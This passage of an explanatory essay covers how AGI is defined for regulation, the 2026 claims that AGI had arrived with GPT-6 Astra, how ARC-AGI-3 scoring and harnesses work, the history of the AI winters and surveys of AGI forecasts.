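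But the link between computing and ability weakens over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched two years later with less than 10²⁵. As chips get cheaper, more unremarkable models will also pass the threshold. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer before it answers, and neither the European nor the Californian threshold counts that computing.

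Correcting for this drift requires someone with the authority to change the number. The European Commission can amend its threshold, subject to objections from the EU's Parliament and member states. The Sanders-Casar bill would have the head of the new department adjust it every year. In California, a state agency will recommend changes annually, but the legislature has to pass them. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress. Slow procedures protect companies from arbitrary changes but could leave the threshold years out of date.

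Regulators could instead test for dangerous abilities directly, which doesn't require a definition of AGI. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's summary. Secrecy keeps developers from training their models on the questions, but it also makes a bad result harder to challenge. Because testing every model would be expensive, the most practical design is probably to use computing as a filter to choose which models to test, then base safeguards on the results. California's law roughly follows this design, except that companies set the capability thresholds. Regulators would also need a power like the European Commission's to add a capable model that the filter misses.

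The concept of AGI is more useful when planning for effects that no single model causes. Suppose a thousand specialized systems, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, together took over most office work. None would pass a threshold for dangerous models, and perhaps none would be dangerous, but a labor ministry would still face mass unemployment. Planning for AGI would lead the ministry to prepare for the loss of many kinds of work at once, which a list of dangerous abilities would not.

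The Pentagon's committee can use the term AGI this way because it has to prepare for several possible futures and doesn't need to certify that one has arrived. It still has to state its assumptions about each one, including whether only a few laboratories can afford to run the system or every army can buy it.

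## The claims in 2026 that AGI had arrived

In 2026 four academics, the head of Nvidia, the president of OpenAI and a research firm all said that AGI had arrived, but they meant different things by it.

### The claims before September

Academics made the first of these claims in February, in a comment in *Nature*. Chen and colleagues argued that a system has general intelligence if it is competent in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and performs strongly within them. They compared AI with individual people, none of whom can do everything.

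Chen and colleagues used three tiers of evidence, according to Erika Johnson, who wrote about their comment for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges identified the model GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The middle tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third should not be required because so few people reach it.

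Chen and colleagues also reject several common objections. They argue that intelligence doesn't require a working body, since Stephen Hawking could barely move, and that hallucination doesn't rule it out, since people have false memories. They treat autonomy as separate from intelligence, whereas OpenAI's Charter makes it part of the definition of AGI. They could therefore be right about intelligence even if no AI could do a job on its own.

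The next claim came from Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion within five to 20 years. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." But Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, points out two qualifications. Huang noted that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

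By that standard, an AI could qualify as AGI with one briefly popular app, even if it failed at most other work. Huang also did not name an AI that had built such a company, so his claim was a prediction. In August he told investors that the AGI milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot (2026).

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after its largest training run so far. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He said he had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but it had come in bits and pieces. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026)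 adds that Brockman saw computer use as a possible start of the AGI era. Astra can fill out forms, edit spreadsheets and navigate websites, often faster than a person.

The claim used the vaguer of OpenAI's two definitions, "generally smarter than humans", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently told a podcast that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here, as Information Age reports.

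OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, did not claim AGI. It reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar games. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

Other results in the announcement were less impressive. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra beat every rival in the table but scored only 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it scored 57%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65%. Fable 5.1 also led on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These results don't rule out AGI, but they make it hard to see why it would have arrived with Astra in particular.

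Three days later Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on X in reply to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, the birthplace of AGI. Crusoe built OpenAI's data center there. Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's financial interest doesn't make his claim false, but nobody could check it because he didn't define AGI. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

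### How the ARC-AGI tests work

Of the evidence for Astra, its score on ARC-AGI-3 bears most directly on a definition of AGI. François Chollet created the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each task in that first test shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help. People need about 30 seconds per task.

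AI systems did poorly on the ARC-AGI test for years. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the tasks, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came next. A harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, with rules that take people about five minutes to find. Astra scored 98.5% on the first version and 95% on the second.

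*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper by the foundation that runs the tests, describes how training could by then prepare a model for them. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colors that the test assigns to each number, although the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor the test. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training. A developer could also train a model on millions of generated puzzles similar to those in the test, so that it would need to learn very little during the test itself.

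ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what each key does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and most of them are private.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, because someone who tries everything will sometimes win without understanding the game. Counting actions also allows a fairer comparison between people and machines than counting seconds or electricity. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, its score for that level is

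*S* = (*h* / *a*)²,

with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. An AI that completes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions, then fails the other two, gets 10% for the game.

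Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some ordinary people can solve each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. The baseline for a level is the median among those who completed it, so an AI that matches the baseline everywhere does better than most of the participants did.

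In March the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The squared formula produces lower scores than a simple count of completed levels would, but it does not fully account for a score this low. The foundation stopped a model after five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level just before that limit would still have scored 4%. The models were therefore failing most levels. The foundation found that two later models often noticed a real effect, such as a key that rotated an object, but built a false theory of the game around it (ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*).

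### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results for the model, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, discards the model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model chose to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long.

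| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| By August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| By August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the Provider Adapter. The November figures for the Provider Adapter come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the standard harness figures the same month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

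OpenAI's announcement compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the two figures come from different harnesses and the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a large improvement in one generation. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported in August that Sol could beat Opus 5's 30.2% if it kept its reasoning between moves. Some of the apparent jump to 99.9% therefore came from the change of harness.

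Memory seems to account for most of the gap between Astra's two scores. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than on the standard harness at maximum effort. Its best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out the same things repeatedly and can't recover anything it didn't write down.

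The 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra can do in practice, because any developer can switch on the features behind it. The standard harness deletes the model's train of thought between moves, which is an odd disadvantage, since people keep theirs. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed on the standard harness too, by deciding for itself what is worth writing down. The standard harness is also better for comparing models, because no company designed it around its own product.

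The adapter is different from a harness that contains hints about the games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness of that kind after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one other game from 0% to 97.1%, but the score on another stayed at 0%. Such a result partly measures the researchers' intelligence. OpenAI says its settings do not target ARC-AGI-3, and Astra scored its 99.9% on private games, so hints about particular games can't explain that score.

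Still, a good harness can greatly raise an older model's score. Strands Agents reported that its open-source harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.2% to 99.95%, presumably on the public games, which are easier. If the result also holds on the private games, much of the ability that people credited to Astra already existed in an earlier model that few had called AGI.

### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

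With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept track of objects, rules and plans in a compact notation that it invented for each game. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could win, and called the result a major milestone.

ARC Prize nevertheless said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a small part of that ability. Their rules never change, each has a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A new employee, by contrast, has to deal with goals that nobody has fully worked out and colleagues who change their minds. ARC Prize also says it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would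 not be proof of AGI.

This is a sound reason for caution, but it means the test can't settle the question, not that Astra falls short. A score near zero was good evidence against AGI on Chollet's definition, since people could learn the games and AI could not. A score near 100% removes that evidence but leaves the rest of the definition untested. There is also some disagreement about what the test measures. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend more on perception than on planning. The foundation had concluded in March that perception was not the limiting factor, because models could solve some games once they had the right strategy.

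### Critics, and one research firm that agreed

Gary Marcus, who had helped write the 2025 definition behind the AGI Score, replied to Huang within hours. He complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

Marcus was more generous about the model. gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, reproduces his first reaction. He thought Astra looked like a real advance, and he felt vindicated because he had long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, like the ones Astra wrote during the games. But he wanted to know how robust this ability was, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks outside the laboratory. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old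 can do and Astra can't.

Marcus also pointed to a bet. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks, which they set out in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. They agreed that eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. The tasks fall into three groups:

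- Four are things they might expect of ordinary adults: follow a new film and know when to laugh, understand a new novel, write a short biography without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- Two require an expert: write a persuasive legal brief without made-up cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs.
- Four are at the limit of human ability: write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

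Marcus wrote after Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks in the bet. That became harder to maintain on September 8, when OpenAI published its computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is relevant to the last two tasks. The judges would still have to decide whether the proof counts as the required kind of scientific discovery, how much people contributed to it, and whether AI can translate other mathematicians' proofs as reliably as the bet demands.

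The research firm Forrester took the opposite view from Marcus. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, starting with "competent AGI" between 2026 and 2030. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judged that Astra had reached this first stage. Forrester gave Astra full credit for building tools, but passed it "just barely" on learning because it loses what it has learned when a session ends. Forrester called collaboration the weak point, since AI models do not adapt to someone's preferences over months as a colleague would.

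The verdict depends heavily on how Forrester described the first stage. Its general definition requires software to act autonomously and across domains, but a first-stage, or "competent", AGI only has to be effective in a specific domain and under close supervision. A system could therefore reach the first stage without meeting Forrester's definition of AGI. The evidence for tool-building is also narrower than it appears. Astra wrote its own software libraries in a third harness, which let it run code, not in the runs that produced the two main scores.

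### Whether anyone moved the goalposts

Forrester accuses Astra's critics of raising the standard from AGI toward superintelligence, and critics could accuse Forrester, Huang and Brockman of lowering it until Astra met it. One way to test both charges is to check whether people changed their standard after seeing the result.

Forrester's main example is Marcus, who it says helped develop one definition and then "shifted the debate" to the ten tasks. But the bet was made before the definition and almost two years before Astra, so he did not invent the tasks to exclude Astra. Forrester is right that the tasks set a very high standard. Even an AI that did everything in the first two groups would need two tasks from the hardest group to reach eight. Most well-educated adults would not reach eight. An AI could therefore match such an adult, as the 2025 definition requires, and still lose the bet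 for Brundage. The four ordinary tasks are a better test of that definition, and failing any of them would be much stronger evidence against AGI than not winning an Oscar.

ARC Prize kept its definition of AGI too, but it replaces its tests whenever AI masters them. It calls the gap between AI and people a moving target by definition. Replacing the tests is reasonable as long as untrained people can pass the new ones, because each new test then shows something that people can do and AI can't. Tests may soon stop meeting that condition, because ARC Prize says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, and few people could pass a test of either. If it used such tests to deny that an AI was AGI, Forrester's complaint would be fair.

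People sometimes have a good reason to raise a standard. In 1950, the computer scientist Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if judges could not tell it from a person in a written conversation. Kahn recounts that in 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman officially passed a competition based on this test, even though it lacked most human mental abilities. People then asked for more because they had learned that the test was too easy.

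The charge of lowering the bar fits Huang best. In March he accepted a billion-dollar company as the standard, in August he called the milestone senseless, and in September he announced AGI without citing any standard. Brockman chose an existing phrase, "generally smarter than humans", over the Charter's definition, which would have required OpenAI to show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. A score of 41% on a benchmark of professional tasks would have been weak evidence for that. Forrester set its first stage low, but it had published the criteria a year earlier and did not lower them afterward.

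Chen and colleagues also say they are restoring a fair standard, since critics demand perfect reliability and great discoveries from AI but not from any one person. This answers the harder half of Marcus's list, but is a weaker answer to the results of March 2026, when the best models failed at games that members of the public had learned in minutes. Chen and colleagues could reply that every mind has gaps, and later scores suggest that this one was partly due to memory. But if intelligence is the ability to learn unfamiliar things, as in definitions like Chollet's, then being unable to do so is more serious than lacking one skill among many.

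The people who had fixed their criteria in advance mostly kept to them, and they disagreed about Astra because those criteria differed.

### What share prices did on September 8

Investors had their first chance to react to Huang's post on Tuesday, September 8, after a holiday weekend. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, rose 15% and SoftBank rose 2%, while Nvidia fell 2%. Nvidia had slipped 0.3% when Huang made his claim in March.

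Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, pointed out that the companies whose shares rose were the ones most dependent on OpenAI. In his view, Astra had given OpenAI the leading model for the first time in about a year, which was good news for its suppliers and backers. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone and had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, so he thought traders were selling its shares to buy others. On this account, investors were reacting to OpenAI's position among its competitors, whether or not they believed AGI had arrived.

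One day's prices can't show much more than that. Astra had come out the previous Thursday, so investors had already been able to trade on it on Friday, and the Navier–Stokes proof appeared on the Tuesday itself. The economist Basil Halperin also told Roytburg that share prices are a poor measure of belief in AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly listed, and competition could keep AI companies' profits modest. He prefers to use real interest rates.

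## The two AI winters

Expectations of AI have collapsed twice, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s. People now call these periods AI winters because funding and interest fell after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. Skeptics often cite them as precedents for the present boom, but the two winters had different causes. The first followed predictions of machines as intelligent as people, and the second came after much narrower programs disappointed commercially.

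### What researchers promised in the 1950s and 1960s

In the summer of 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network. Rosenblatt (1958) wrote that the world was about to see a machine that could recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control". The New York Times reported that the Navy, which paid for the work, expected the perceptron to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* recounts that a second article appeared on July 13 under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

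The Navy had demonstrated a program that learned, after about 50 trials, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Rosenblatt's later machine, the Mark I, used 400 light sensors to sort simple images.

A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It can't detect when exactly one of two lights is on. It must output no when both are off, so the threshold can't be below zero. It must output yes for either light alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The two weights together then exceed it too, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both lights are on. In 1969 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of limits like this one, and funding for neural networks nearly disappeared. Networks with more layers, like those in today's AI, do not have this limit.

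Most leading researchers preferred programs that manipulated symbols according to logical rules, and they made promises just as large. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. His most famous forecast, usually dated to 1965, was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

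Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up the originals of many early predictions, traces this prediction to 1960 and thinks people exaggerate it. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage without being better than machines at anything. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at bookkeeping and twice as productive at gardening, and there are too few machines for all the work, it makes sense to leave the gardening to people. Simon's forecast of machines' abilities was therefore as sweeping as it sounds, although his forecast for employment was milder.

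Journalists also exaggerated. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, a quote he vehemently denied. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and imagined a Stanford robot exploring the moon for months, though the robot could barely travel down a straight corridor.

Many experts were more cautious than the famous optimists. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

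### The ALPAC report on machine translation

The first large funding cut came in machine translation. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded research on it for about a decade, mainly because they wanted to read Russian documents. In 1964 they had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, to review the results.

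In a 1954 demonstration, a program had translated a few carefully chosen sentences well. Ten years later, programs translating ordinary scientific articles produced text that was mostly decipherable but sometimes wrong. The committee concluded that there was no useful machine translation and no immediate prospect of any. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers it unfair to compare the four later programs with a demonstration built for a handful of sentences, especially since two of the programs were still prototypes.

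The committee's economic argument was stronger. Readers needed about twice as long for raw machine output as for a good human translation. Let *H* be the cost of a human translation, *M* the lower cost of a machine translation, and *t* the cost of one reader's time with the human version. For *n* readers, the human translation is cheaper overall if

*H* + *nt* < *M* + 2*nt*, or *n* > (*H* − *M*) / *t*.

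The committee put the break-even point at about 20 readers. It also found no shortage of translators, since around 500 in the Washington area were looking for work and no government post was vacant.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put government spending on machine translation and related work at $20 million. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer, because the total included computer equipment and other research. After the report, substantial federal funding stopped for about 20 years, though a project at Wayne State University continued until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975. Georgetown University, whose system the committee criticized, had received no funding since 1963. The committee still wanted computers to be used in the study of language, and its chairman, John Pierce, recommended in the report that $2.5–3 million a year be spent on computational linguistics.

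Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor and did not justify their cost. In his view, the committee's main mistake was to consider only the needs of American scientists and agencies, when international business also needed translations.

### The Lighthill report and the cuts of the 1970s

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician who did not work in AI, to assess the field. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He divided AI into three kinds of work: automation for practical purposes, computer models of the brain and mind, and "building robots", which was supposed to connect the other two. This third category included programs that played games or moved imaginary blocks around a table. Lighthill found respectable though disappointing progress in the first two categories, but he doubted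 that there was a good case for the third, or that AI was a single field.

Lighthill blamed many of the failures on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider. If there are 10 options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-step plans. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 3,000 years, and one ten times as fast could plan only one step further in the same time. Lighthill observed that programs avoided this problem only when people gave them detailed knowledge of a particular subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. This was a serious objection to the hope for general methods of reasoning, and he was largely right about the methods of his time.

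Lighthill was not a neutral judge, however. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the beginning. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that the council wanted the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, objected that Lighthill's categories left out what most AI researchers were doing, which was studying intelligence itself.

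After the report, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities, according to one history that Muehlhauser quotes. Official confidence in the field stayed low for almost a decade.

In the United States, the largest funder was the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. It gave a few laboratories money with hardly any conditions. In 1973 Congress barred the agency, by then renamed DARPA (the added D is for Defense), from funding work without a direct military purpose. Haigh attributes this to fears during the Vietnam War that the military had too much influence over universities, so AI research could have lost funding even if researchers had delivered what they promised.

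Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. The main American association for AI researchers, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst period. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in books also became more common. Historians disagree on the dates. One starts the period of disappointment in 1966, while another, Nils Nilsson, calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

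Haigh's membership figures make it hard to describe the 1970s as a collapse of the whole field, although they measure interest rather than money, and he grants that the famous laboratories may have suffered. The figures fit a narrower account, in which a few governments cut funding for particular projects and the people who lost it later wrote the histories. AI was vulnerable to such cuts because it had few products to sell. OpenAI now takes in billions of dollars a year from customers, so no government committee could do to it what ALPAC did to machine translation.

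### Expert systems and the boom of the 1980s

The next boom grew out of the kind of program Lighthill had praised, the expert system, which applies rules taken from human specialists. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor, and wrote down rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms and this test result, suspect this infection". A separate program, the inference engine, chained the rules together, so that the conclusion of one could satisfy the condition of the next. When the system made a mistake, the engineer followed the chain back to the faulty rule and asked the specialist how to correct it. A company could also reuse the engine for another subject by loading different rules.

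Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who led the work on DENDRAL, believed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. The best evidence for this came from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. Its customers ordered VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and employees had to work out which components each order needed. The first version of a program called XCON did this with 480 rules. DEC reported that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Sales of AI software and hardware grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

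Governments joined in because they were afraid of Japan. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. It eventually spent about $400 million on the project. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain responded with the Alvey program, worth about £350 million including contributions from industry, and Europe with the ESPRIT research program. American companies pooled some of their research in a consortium. DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years from 1983 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which it had sold to Congress by promising military uses such as self-driving vehicles.

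These promises were large, but few concerned general intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that a search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The failure of expert systems is therefore weak evidence about AGI forecasts, though it shows that a successful product can lead people to expect too much of similar ones.

### Why the second boom ended

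Expert systems didn't learn, so people had to update them. Companies that had bought them to replace scarce experts found they needed to hire specialists, who were also scarce, to maintain them. Whenever DEC introduced a new component, someone had to write rules for it and check that they didn't conflict with the old ones. By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

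DEC could afford this. Even if each of the 59 had cost $150,000 a year, the total would have been under $9 million, far less than the savings it reported. Few other companies had a task as large and well defined as configuring computers. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems that together saved an estimated $10 million a year, an average of $100,000 each. A system that saved that much but needed one full-time specialist might barely have paid for itself. XCON's savings were therefore a poor guide to what the average customer would gain.

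The makers of Lisp machines had a different problem, which was competition from cheaper hardware. Lisp was the main programming language for AI in the United States, but it ran slowly on ordinary computers because it checked data types and managed memory while a program was running. Two companies founded by people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could run Lisp about as well for much less money, and the market for the specialized machines collapsed even though Lisp programs were as useful as before. Any company that sells specialized equipment for AI risks losing customers in the same way.

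DARPA's work on speech recognition went well, but the agency cut back because other projects disappointed and the Reagan administration was reducing budgets. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing research toward fast numerical calculation. Japan's project ended in 1992 without the intelligent computers it had promised.

Some researchers had seen the danger. At a conference in 1984, when the boom was near its height, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the military's vehicles and the Japanese project failed, startups went bankrupt and everyone renamed their research. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

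Haigh considers this winter real, and dates it from the late 1980s to about 2010, when books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak. But it was not uniform either. In South Korea, funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 1991 the two main American computing societies made AI one of ten subjects that every computer science student should study. Research on neural networks also continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", so the popularity of the term "artificial intelligence" did not reflect much of the work that led to today's systems.

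### Whether AI is always 20 years away

The early failures led to a joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. *How We’re Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this against a collection of 257 predictions published since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which someone gave a 50% probability. He had to use his judgment for phrases such as "within thirty years".

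Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the joke. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

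They also looked at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed and found a similar spread of waiting times. They concluded that newer predictions might contain the same errors. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the sample is small and only predictions with early dates could have failed by 2012. The median date of the whole collection was 2030, which no longer looks too optimistic now that some people claim AGI has arrived.

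Their most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not classify people as experts or non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" meant an expert's intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. As a result, several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong recalculated the results by occupation:

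| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now differ considerably, though some contain only a few people. The figures don't show that AGI researchers know more than other AI researchers, since people who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it.

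AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes further corrections. Its researchers removed duplicates, predictions repeated by the same person within ten years, and large surveys that the collection had counted as single predictions. After they added some missing predictions, the total was 65. All six predictions from before 1980 gave waiting times below the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64, so the pioneers were probably unusually optimistic. The typical waiting time changed little after that.

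But the collection is not a representative sample of opinion at any date. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of the predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts also found that dates in surveys tend to be about a decade later than those in public statements by similar people, probably because people with surprising views are keener to publicize them.

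## What experts, forecasters and the public have predicted

Published predictions overrepresent people who were keen to make them. Surveys reduce this bias by asking a defined group the same question, and repeating the question shows how opinion changes. AI researchers now expect human-level AI more than a decade sooner than they did in 2016, but rewording the question has shifted their answers by much more than that.

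### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known series of expert surveys comes from AI Impacts and its collaborators. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about the full automation of labor, which would come when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The team asked both questions again in 2022 and 2023, and reported the 2023 answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

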